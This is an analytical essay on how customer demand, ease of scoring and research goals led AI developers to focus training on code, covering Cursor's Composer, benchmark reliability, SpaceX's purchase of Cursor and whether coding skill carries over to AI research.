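Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It gave the model more pre-training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models gives an idea of what the extra training achieved.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in tests that Cursor ran. Figures in brackets are the model developer's published results. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual contains repairs to code in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line tasks.

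| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored about 9 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's measurement, but less than one point higher than the Kimi K2.5 score Moonshot published. Its advantage was therefore largest on tests that Cursor wrote, in the editor Cursor had trained it for. Cursor's customers may well get that benefit, but it doesn't show an equal improvement at programming in general.

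Cursor also ran a more controlled experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put all three through the same later stages. The copies that became better at predicting code also scored higher in reinforcement learning. Because the copies differed only in how much code training they received, this is good evidence that extra training on code improves coding skill beyond what a general model already has. Three copies are too few to establish how the benefit would grow in a much larger model.

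Specialising a model in software makes it less capable at other work. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor argues that a model has limited capacity, so devoting all of it to software engineering in Cursor makes it better and cheaper at that job. A company that also sells to lawyers and accountants has less reason to specialise its model this way.

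### Test scores as advertising

Businesses can't easily measure which coding assistant will help them most, so published scores appeal to both buyers and sellers. The most widely quoted scores have come from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from open source projects, each with hidden tests that check the model's solution. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems that human reviewers checked. Its scores became a standard part of model announcements, and The Decoder called it the benchmark "everyone has been competing on" in a headline.

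Competition on such a test could steer training even if no customer mentioned it. A SWE-bench problem has the same form as a reinforcement learning task, so a developer that wants a higher score knows what kind of training tasks to buy. Barber and Denain report that many early coding environments resembled SWE-bench Verified, and that sellers have since moved toward more realistic ones with a project tracker and a code editor. We can only infer that developers bought the early kind to raise their scores, because the same tasks also teach skills that customers use.

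In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. The problems came from public projects, so their solutions had probably been in the models' training text. A model trained on the solution to a problem can pass the test without being able to fix a new bug.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and concluded that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, so a model that repaired every bug correctly could score as low as 84 percent. Above that level, a higher score may partly reflect luck or memorization, and small differences between leading models mean very little.

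Cursor also complained that SWE-bench problems mostly involve isolated bugs. A typical fix in the Verified and Multilingual versions changes only 7 to 10 lines, while the median CursorBench task changes 181. CursorBench instructions are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters, because programmers rarely explain everything to an assistant. Cursor noted that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, nearly matched GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 73.3 percent to GPT-5's 74.9 percent, although broader tests showed a larger gap.

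Even on a sound test, the harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 77.3 percent of Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's report and 64.8 percent in Cursor's. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI's safety filters blocked three tasks, which Cursor scored as failures. A developer who advertises the higher score is reporting the model's performance under conditions a customer may not have.

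CursorBench avoids some of these problems because its tasks aren't public, but that also means outsiders can't check it, and Cursor uses it to sell a model that Cursor trained. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on its hard version of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. These independent results are better evidence than Cursor's own chart that Composer can compete with more expensive models.

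### SpaceX buys Cursor

By early 2026 Cursor had customers, usage data and a working method for training coding models, but not enough computing power. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting on 5 January and told employees that the company had to build its own models, according to 鲍. The meeting added urgency to existing work, since Cursor had released the first Composer the previous October. The company still depended on Moonshot for its starting model, and in April it wrote that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute".

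Musk's AI company, xAI, had one of the world's largest groups of AI computers, Colossus, but no coding product that could compete with Claude Code or Codex. SpaceX had absorbed xAI and Colossus in February. In 2025, xAI had spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings and taken in $3.2 billion, mostly from the social network X, 鲍 reports. Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right the first time around", according to The Indian Express. Two of its co-founders had recently left after he reportedly complained about its coding tools.

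SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership on 21 April. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (Deutscher, 2026). The $10 billion would have consisted of a $1.5 billion payment and $8.5 billion of computing resources, according to SpaceX's filings, which suggests how much Cursor wanted access to Colossus.

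On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. It promised to pay $10 billion in most cases if the deal fell through, but $4 billion if competition authorities blocked it, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The sale closed in August.

SpaceX paid about 22 times Cursor's reported run-rate of $2.7 billion, but the terms don't specify how much of the price was for Cursor's record of how programmers work. The purchase also included a popular editor, a team that could train models and a sales operation, none of them priced separately. Before the April partnership, investors were already discussing a funding round that valued Cursor at more than $50 billion. SpaceX also paid in newly valuable shares, so the purchase diluted existing shareholders by only about 3.4 percent.

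Joint training began well before the sale closed. Deutscher writes that SpaceX reportedly gave Cursor tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips used for AI training, to develop Composer 2.5. In May, Cursor announced that the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total computing. In July they released Grok 4.5, the first of xAI's Grok models that Cursor helped train. SpaceX trained it on code, science, engineering and mathematics, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor called it "the first we've built for more than software engineering".

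Work on a coding product contributed to Grok 4.5, a general model. Business Today's *SpaceX buys Cursor for $60 billion* describes the model as focused on coding, finance and law. When SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, Cursor cited the next version, Grok 4.6, as an early example of what the companies could build together. But on the day of the closing, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

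By June, Musk had also claimed that recent versions of Grok had improved markedly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data, as 鲍 reports. Tab's results make this plausible because they show Cursor's data can improve a model. But testing the claim would require comparing two versions of Grok that differed only in whether they had trained on that data. SpaceX was gaining access to Cursor's training methods over the same months, which could explain some or all of the improvement. Musk also had an interest in the claim because he was about to ask investors to accept a $60 billion purchase.

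It isn't clear which data he meant. In February, Cursor promised in its Slack app directory entry that data from customers with Privacy Mode off would be used "never for third-party training", and SpaceX was still a third party in June. But Cursor's terms let it train its own models, and it might have counted a jointly trained model as its own. The data could also have been synthetic tasks or the work of Cursor's own engineers, which wouldn't require customers' permission.

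Cursor changed its published terms in July. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated comparison of the old and new versions, Cursor removed the exemption for accounts created before October 2025 and added SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to the companies whose data retention policies customers should check. The record's machine-written summary describes the practical effect as unchanged.

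That summer, while developing Grok Bot, a personal agent that SpaceX introduced in August, Cursor's engineers looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation alone doesn't show that any had. But customers who had let Cursor use their data to improve a code editor in 2025 now had to consider whether that permission also covered a general-purpose model from Cursor's new owner.

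## Did customers cause the focus on code, or would it have happened anyway?

Customers' money and data can make coding models better, but AI companies might have focused on code without either. Four competing explanations lead to different predictions about when companies turned to code and which other skills improved alongside it.

The commercial explanation is that AI developers focused on code because customers paid for it. If so, they would have moved staff and computing to code after seeing large sales, whether their own or a rival's. Companies with mostly consumer customers would have turned to code later than those that sold to programmers, and skills that few people pay for would have lagged.

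Alternatively, code may have been the easiest thing to train on. The web contains an enormous amount of it, and a test suite can score an attempt in seconds. If so, models would have improved quickly at code regardless of revenue, and also at other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics. They would have improved more slowly at work that an expert has to score, even if customers would pay well for it.

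AI companies may also have wanted better tools for their own engineers. If so, they would have used coding tools internally before selling them, and would have kept improving them even if sales were disappointing.

Finally, some developers may have aimed from the start to automate AI research, with programming as the first step. If so, they would have planned this before coding revenue arrived, and they would have trained models for work that few customers buy, such as running machine learning experiments.

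Several of these explanations can be true at once. A developer that wants to automate research still has to pay for computers, and sales of coding assistants help fund them. The commercial explanation requires only that developers would have devoted a noticeably smaller share of their effort to code if nobody had been buying coding assistants.

### What came before the revenue

The table sets the main investments in code beside the sales of the time. Dollar amounts are run-rates unless marked otherwise.

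| Date | Investment or decision | Sales around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's first Codex model | none (the preview was free) |
| After 2021 | OpenAI's Codex team dissolves | GitHub starts charging for Copilot in June 2022 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cursor at about $50 million five months later |
| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1, a reasoning model | Anthropic at about $1 billion in December, from all uses |
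| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code | Anthropic books $376 million in the quarter, from all uses |
| April and May 2025 | OpenAI releases the Codex agent and Anthropic releases Claude 4 | Anthropic at about $3 billion in May |
| February and March 2026 | OpenAI releases a stronger coding model, then refocuses on coding and business users | Claude Code at over $2.5 billion |
| April 2026 | Google forms a coding team, and SpaceX announces its partnership with Cursor | Cursor at about $3 billion |
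| August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor, and Google negotiates with Mechanize | Anthropic at over $65 billion at the end of July |

OpenAI trained the 2021 Codex model before GitHub had charged anyone for Copilot, so existing sales can't explain that decision. But the Codex team later dissolved as OpenAI's focus moved to GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (2026).

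The three non-commercial explanations don't easily account for that decision. Code was still plentiful and easy to score, and OpenAI's engineers still needed tools. A company set on automating AI research through programming would also have had good reason to keep its programming team. OpenAI may have expected a larger general model to write better code than a specialised one, in which case ending the team wouldn't mean it had lost interest in code.

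Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made editors like Cursor much more useful, also came before large coding revenue. Cursor's revenue run-rate was only about $50 million five months after the release. If Cursor had paid all of that to Anthropic, the payments would have made up about 5 percent of the $1 billion run-rate Anthropic reached in December 2024.

Still, Anthropic could expect a market for coding assistants, since by June 2024 GitHub had been selling Copilot for two years. An early investment in code doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because companies often invest for customers they expect to have, as drug makers seem to do.

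The reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, are clearer evidence that ease of scoring drew developers to code. OpenAI advertised o1 with its results in mathematics and programming competitions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no large coding business, chose the same two subjects for a similar model, R1, and published its method in January 2025. A program compared R1's answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and ran its code against tests.

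Anthropic's run-rate revenue tripled in the five months to May 2025, with code generation a key area of growth, and the company had optimised its new Claude 4 models for code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic triples revenue to $3 billion*. Training a model takes months, so Anthropic must have begun work on Claude 4 when its coding revenue was much smaller. The focus on code may therefore not have been a response to this growth in sales, although it looks like one.

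### An accidental product

Claude Code, which later brought in billions of dollars, doesn't seem to have started as a plan to win the coding assistant market. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, says in Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* that its design "was not intentional at all". It had a predecessor inside Anthropic, a research project called Clide.

*The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026), a Business Insider profile, reports that Anthropic had privately given Cursor a similar account, calling Claude Code mainly a research effort. The profile's source for this is one person familiar with the discussions.

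Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the product to a large customer it was about to compete with. Cherny's story makes the assurance more believable, though he also works for Anthropic and was describing a success in hindsight. If both accounts are accurate, they support the idea that coding agents grew out of research and in-house tools. But they explain only where the product came from. The model inside Claude Code could already program well, and Anthropic may have trained it to do so in order to sell access to Cursor and others.

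Engineers at other companies wanted such tools too. Google was working on an internal coding agent called Agent Smith, which employees could direct from their phones, according to Mint's *Google taps Sergey Brin to lead a specialized AI strike team*.

Claude Code, a rival's coding agent, had spread widely through Microsoft's major engineering teams by January 2026, even though Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot (Fortune, 2026). A company can therefore equip its engineers without training a leading coding model, so wanting tools for them is a weak reason to spend billions of dollars on such a model.

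### OpenAI changes course

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer redirecting its work after a rival's sales rose. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, told staff that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to regain its lead among software developers and business customers. She said the company couldn't let "side quests" distract it. Chief executive Sam Altman and chief research officer Mark Chen were deciding which areas to cut back, according to Mint's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

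Altman, Simo and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reviewed OpenAI's projects and decided to put resources into Codex because they thought they could sell coding tools to businesses, according to *High-wire act*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next.

OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, on 24 March. According to *No More Side Quests* (Jordamøn, 2026), Sora cost an estimated $15 million a day to run at its peak, while in-app purchases brought in $2.1 million over its whole life, enough to cover less than four hours at the peak rate. The purchases exclude any ChatGPT subscriptions people bought to use Sora, but the gap is so large that this probably matters little.

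Altman later admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes in product direction and fallen behind in pre-training research. OpenAI shifted resources from Sora and other side projects to Codex, and combined the product and computing teams of Codex and ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, which draws on a TIME cover story.

There is less evidence about training itself than about these decisions on staff, products and computing. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*, another Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI released a series of models focused on coding and other professional work as it tried to catch up with Anthropic. But OpenAI has not published how much of its training went to code before and after March 2026. It had released a stronger coding model in February, a month before Simo's speech, so some of the shift was already under way. Claude Code's run-rate had passed $1 billion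 by then, so OpenAI may have had a commercial motive, but the timing doesn't prove it.

The TIME story suggests that customers changed the kind of coding skill OpenAI pursued more than they changed its interest in code. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), OpenAI used to care more about research than products. It paid attention to whether a model could solve problems in laboratory conditions and neglected how developers really work, which can require the model to resume an interrupted task or bring together many files.

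A laboratory problem with a test suite is easy to score, so a developer can train for it without talking to customers. Resuming an interrupted task, however, matters mostly to the product's users. In the online shop example, a model trained only on isolated bugs might fix the double discount but lose track of the work when the programmer comes back from lunch and changes her mind about refunds.

OpenAI's leaders gave technical reasons too. Altman told WIRED that the company's models had become good enough to power very capable coding agents. In the same answer, he called coding a "huge business" and pointed to the general-purpose work it could unlock. According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the new strategy rested on a belief that the company's core language models were the right architecture to bet on. That belief is a reason to drop video, but not to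 favor code over other language work such as law.

Brockman's explanation for merging ChatGPT and Codex was again about competition. In a staff memo quoted by Parekh in *AI*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted "to win across both consumer and enterprise". The company planned to extend Codex to office work before folding in ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had already made a large update to Codex in April, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) described as OpenAI "hitting back" at Anthropic.

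Research automation was also among OpenAI's goals by August 2026. 爱范儿 writes that OpenAI showed TIME's reporter 16 agents working together on research-level mathematics and a system that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work. Few customers buy either. OpenAI may have had this goal for years, but its leaders mostly cited business customers when they explained in the spring why they were moving resources.

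### Google and xAI

Google gave a different reason for a similar change. In April 2026 it assembled a "strike team" to close the gap with Anthropic in coding, involving its co-founder Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Brin wrote in a memo to DeepMind staff that Google had to "turn our models into primary developers". Mint, which relays the story from The Information, describes the eventual aim as models that write their own upgrades.

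Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and depends far less on coding sales than Anthropic does, which makes the research motive plausible. But the timing fits a response to Claude Code better than a long-standing plan. If Google had always put self-improving models first, it wouldn't have needed an urgent catch-up programme more than a year after Claude Code's preview. Anthropic's success may have persuaded Google that the research goal was close, or merely made the spending easier to justify inside the company.

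By August, Google was prepared to spend heavily on training for code. It was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to license technology from Mechanize, a 35-person start-up that builds training environments, and to hire some of its staff, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). That is about $43 million per Mechanize employee, and about three times the company's $500 million valuation when it raised money earlier in the year. The figures come from four unnamed people, the terms could still change, and both companies declined to comment.

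The talks are some of the best evidence that a large company redirected training, because Mechanize makes training material and the recruits would work on Google's models. They also support the explanation that AI training focused on code because code is easy to score. Dina writes that Mechanize wants to automate every job and started with software because a program can grade code. That reason was technical, but Google offered a large sum for the result after a rival's sales had shown what it might be worth.

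At xAI, the shift toward code came through SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. SpaceX said the purchase was meant to expand its presence in the business AI market, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's $60 billion Cursor AI deal*. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* describes coding as one of the few areas of generative AI that make commercial sense so far. More than 3,000 Cursor customers each paid at least $100,000 a year, which gave SpaceX a ready-made business.

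SpaceX also wanted help with training. xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, and Cursor employees had been working on a joint model in xAI's offices for weeks before the June agreement. The commercial reason and the redirected training therefore came at the same time. The Decoder repeats Bloomberg's figure of $3 billion for Cursor's run-rate at the end of April, compared with the $2.7 billion that unnamed reports gave for June. On either figure, coding was already a large business when SpaceX acted.

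Microsoft mainly changed its products and prices, moving Copilot toward agents and metered billing. It has less need to redirect training because it can sell coding tools that run on other companies' models. Its behaviour shows that customers can change what a company sells without much affecting the models it trains.

### Did Anthropic's customers choose its direction?

Anthropic had less to redirect, because it had concentrated on code and operating other software while OpenAI also pursued images and voice. Hindustan Times suggests this narrower focus may explain Anthropic's lead on long tasks. On MirrorCode, a test of work that can take hours or days, the leading model OpenAI released in October 2026 scored below the best model Anthropic offered in July.

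The comparison seems to favour the commercial explanation, since the company with business customers specialised in code and the company with hundreds of millions of consumers didn't. But the focus on code could easily have attracted the customers. Programmers bought Claude because it was good at programming, so Anthropic's customers were partly a result of its earlier choices. Its smaller budget may also have forced it to choose between video, voice and code, and code was both easy to train on and likely to sell.

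OpenAI's change in 2026 is better evidence because OpenAI started with different customers. Throughout 2025 it had strong models, skilled researchers and a large computing budget, and code was as easy to score as it was a year later. The main changes by March 2026 were that agents had become better at finishing long tasks and companies were paying Anthropic more for them. Both probably mattered, but OpenAI's managers talked mostly about Anthropic's customers.

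### Mathematics improved without many buyers

Mathematics is a useful comparison because a computer can check many answers but few people pay for them. FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI, is among the hardest tests. Its top level, Tier 4, has research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

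The two results come from different versions of the test. The first used the original 50 problems, while the second used 43 problems from a corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9 percent of the rest.

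AI models have improved extremely fast at mathematics, a field with few buyers. If customer demand drove the focus of training, that progress should have been slow. Ease of scoring would explain the speed, because reinforcement learning can use any problem with a known answer.

Mathematics could have benefited from commercial demand for something else. Developers advertise their mathematics scores to investors and customers, and they may hope that careful reasoning about equations carries over to code. Coding revenue also helps pay for larger models, which tend to be better at both. The comparison still shows that a skill can improve rapidly without a large market of its own, so code would probably have improved a great deal even with much lower sales.

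### Office work is harder to score

Much of law, finance and general office work is the opposite case, where AI could earn a lot of money but its work is hard to score automatically. Office workers outside software far outnumber programmers, but no test suite can confirm that a contract protects the client or that a market analysis addresses the right question.

The available results on professional work are better than a simple version of the ease-of-scoring explanation would predict. According to Jordamøn, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 83 percent on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, and came first in law and finance on APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor. In GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged at least as good.

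A single score can't show how fast these skills improved, and OpenAI was using GDPval to promote the model to businesses. The tasks also come with complete instructions and end with a document that someone can judge, which is rarely true of a long legal case. An 83 percent score therefore measures performance on the office work that is easiest to test, and is weak evidence about the rest.

Products for office work arrived later than those for programming. Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for people who don't write code, in January 2026, 11 months after the preview of Claude Code. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work followed in July. Office workers outnumber programmers, so if the size of the potential market had decided the order, products for office work might have come first.

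Cowork also shows why developers might train for code with other customers in mind. Fortune reported that Cherny's team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code, after users had begun using the coding agent for tasks such as filing taxes and booking theatre tickets. An agent that can search a project, edit files and recover from errors has much of what it needs to work on spreadsheets and reports. Training for code therefore let developers reach a larger market with little extra work, which may be part of what Altman meant by the general-purpose work that coding can unlock.

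Demand can also make a field easier to score. Suppose a lawyer who charges $200 an hour takes 15 minutes to grade each attempt at a contract. Grading 64 attempts costs $3,200, far too much for ordinary training. If she spends four hours writing a checklist that another model can apply, it costs $800, and the developer can reuse it in every training run. A developer might pay for this kind of scoring once enough law firms want the product.

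The checklist is a poorer guide than a good test suite, because a model can learn to satisfy every item and still write a bad contract. But it means that how easily work can be scored depends partly on what AI developers spend. Growing orders for office-work training environments suggest that they have started spending on this. In software, programmers had already written the tests for their own purposes, so AI developers got much of the scoring almost free.

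### New models and new sales

Sales can pay for better models, which can in turn increase sales. Yeni Şafak reports, citing the prospectus, that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure covers all of Anthropic's revenue, not just revenue from coding.

Anthropic was growing so fast that newer models could have supplied most of its revenue without any customers switching from older ones. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third quarter. If customers had kept spending the full $4.7 billion on the first quarter's models and put every additional dollar into newer ones, the newer models would have supplied 72 percent of third-quarter revenue.

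For the share to exceed 80 percent, older models must have earned less than about $3.4 billion in the third quarter. By this rough estimate, customers moved at least $1.3 billion of quarterly spending from old models to new ones. The dates don't line up exactly, since a model released in February 2026 would have turned six months old in the middle of the quarter.

Sales of older models fell, which suggests that better models drove much of the growth, since a larger market alone would have raised sales of old and new models alike. But some customers may have switched only because an app changed its default model, and others may have been attracted by price, since Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September.

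Customers who switch this quickly also put pressure on training. A developer that earns four-fifths of its revenue from models less than six months old would soon lose customers if it stopped releasing new ones. When it plans its next model, it has to consider the heaviest users of agents, who seem to be mostly software engineers. More capable models may have created this market, but by 2026 the market gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep improving the same skills.

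### Which explanation fits which period

Technical opportunity best explains the focus on code in 2021 and 2022. OpenAI had a model that could learn from code on the web, and its partner GitHub was willing to try it on programmers. Neither company had coding assistant sales to respond to yet, but the hope of future sales surely played a part, since GitHub planned to charge for Copilot if the preview went well.

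The strongest explanation for the focus on code from 2024 to early 2025 is that code is easy to score. Several developers trained models on mathematics and code at about the same time, although their businesses differed and mathematics had few buyers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in code by then, but its coding revenue was still small when it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The wish for in-house tools helps explain where Claude Code came from, but it explains much less about why the model inside it was already good at programming.

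Customers had more influence on what companies did from the second half of 2025, and by the spring of 2026 they were the main reason for the changes at OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI gave up a well-known video product and moved staff and computing to Codex after Anthropic had shown how much businesses would pay. SpaceX spent $60 billion on a company with the customers and skills that xAI lacked. Without sales of coding assistants, OpenAI would probably have kept more of its computing on video and other consumer products.

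Google and Anthropic both stated aims in 2026 that fit an ambition to automate AI research. According to Infobae, Anthropic says in its prospectus that using each Claude to help build the next makes training more efficient, and it regards this as one of its largest structural advantages. But the prospectus dates from October 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the company intended in 2021 or 2024. Internal plans from those years could show that the goal of automating research came first. The public decisions with known dates fit a simpler sequence, in which AI developers trained models for code because it was easy, found that it sold, and then put more effort into training for it.

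## Do the skills that customers buy carry over to AI research?

By 2026, customer demand was one of the main reasons AI companies trained models to write software. That training speeds up AI research only if researchers need the same skills. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run. Customers pay mostly for engineering, but AI companies also need research judgement.

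### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns to program better if its training tasks start easy and get harder. She first decides whether the idea deserves a month of work. Then she designs a comparison in which six models get the tasks from easiest to hardest and six get the same tasks in random order. She changes the training program to sort the tasks, fixes the bugs this causes, and speeds the program up so that twelve runs fit on her share of the computers. While the models train, she watches for crashes. At the end, the first group scores 2 points higher on average, but scores within each group differ by as much as 8 points. She has to decide whether the gain is real and whether to try the idea on a larger model.

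The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much each step has in common with the work customers buy.

| Step | In the example | Overlap with commercial coding |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is task order worth a month? | Small |
| Designing the experiment | Two groups of six models, same tasks | Small |
| Writing and debugging code | Sort the tasks, repair what breaks | Large |
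| Making code run fast | Fit twelve runs on the available computers | Medium |
| Managing runs | Notice crashes and restart | Medium |
| Interpreting results | Is a 2-point gain real? | Small |

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research down much more finely. Named after a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, it lists more than 60 tasks at a leading AI company under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Its writers also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (little or no human involvement). They call the ratings quite subjective and warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

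Debugging skills carry over the most. An agent can track down a crash in a training program the same way it tracks down a bug that makes an online shop apply a discount twice. Skill at making programs faster carries over less, because customers mostly want faster websites and databases, while researchers need programs that keep thousands of graphics processors busy at once.

Research code can also fail without any visible error. If the shop's refund page breaks, a test fails or a customer complains. But if the researcher's program sorts the tasks in the wrong direction, all twelve models still train, and she may conclude that her idea was bad. An agent that has learned to work until the tests pass may not notice the mistake.

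Much of what customers buy has little use in AI research. Researchers rarely need a checkout page that works on every phone, a connection to a payroll system or a translation of a bank's old programs into a newer language. Practice on these tasks may still improve general habits, such as reading unfamiliar code before changing it. Conversely, few customers pay for help deciding which of five training methods to test on an expensive model, because few train such models.

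### Tests of research engineering

PaperBench tests whether an agent can rebuild the experiments in 20 published AI papers. According to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the agent gets the paper, one graphics processor and 24 hours, and must write the code from scratch without looking at the original code. Another model then grades the result. A full evaluation with this grading cost about $832, or $42 a paper. That is cheap for a test but expensive for training, since 64 attempts at a single paper would cost about $2,700.

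A newer test, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), extends the idea to other sciences. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 59 percent of the available points across 93 tasks, but passed the 90 percent threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of them. It scored 73 percent on modelling, 69 percent on execution and 53 percent on validation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were also weakest on validation. The average score ranged from 34 percent for papers on radio filters to 84 percent for computational materials science, so the overall average is a poor guide to performance in any one field, including AI.

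Scores on older tests have risen quickly. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns a published study from its code and data, the best result rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions, the best result rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026. But on a set of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best systems finished only 20. The competitions in MLE-bench supply the data, the goal and the scoring rule, so they leave out several of the research steps that least resemble commercial coding.

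Anthropic tests each new Claude model on code that AI researchers use every day. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

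The comparison between models is more useful than the figure of 52, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns that the result doesn't measure how much faster real training would run. The company also ran the test itself and doesn't say how long Claude took. Still, few customers buy faster training code, so the rise across models is some evidence that software skill extends to work that researchers need. But Anthropic may have trained Claude on similar problems for its own use, in which case the improvement wouldn't be a by-product of serving customers.

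Debugging skills also seem to carry over to managing training runs. In one case from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding its regular help sessions.

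### Open research questions

All of these tests and examples have a clear goal, such as a faster program or a job that no longer crashes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no program can score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded its work like a conference submission.

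One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was trained on. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and access to the web.

The agents did all the research engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory. The researchers stepped in only to repair the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

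On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave one paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

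AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were working. The researchers' built-in review program never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

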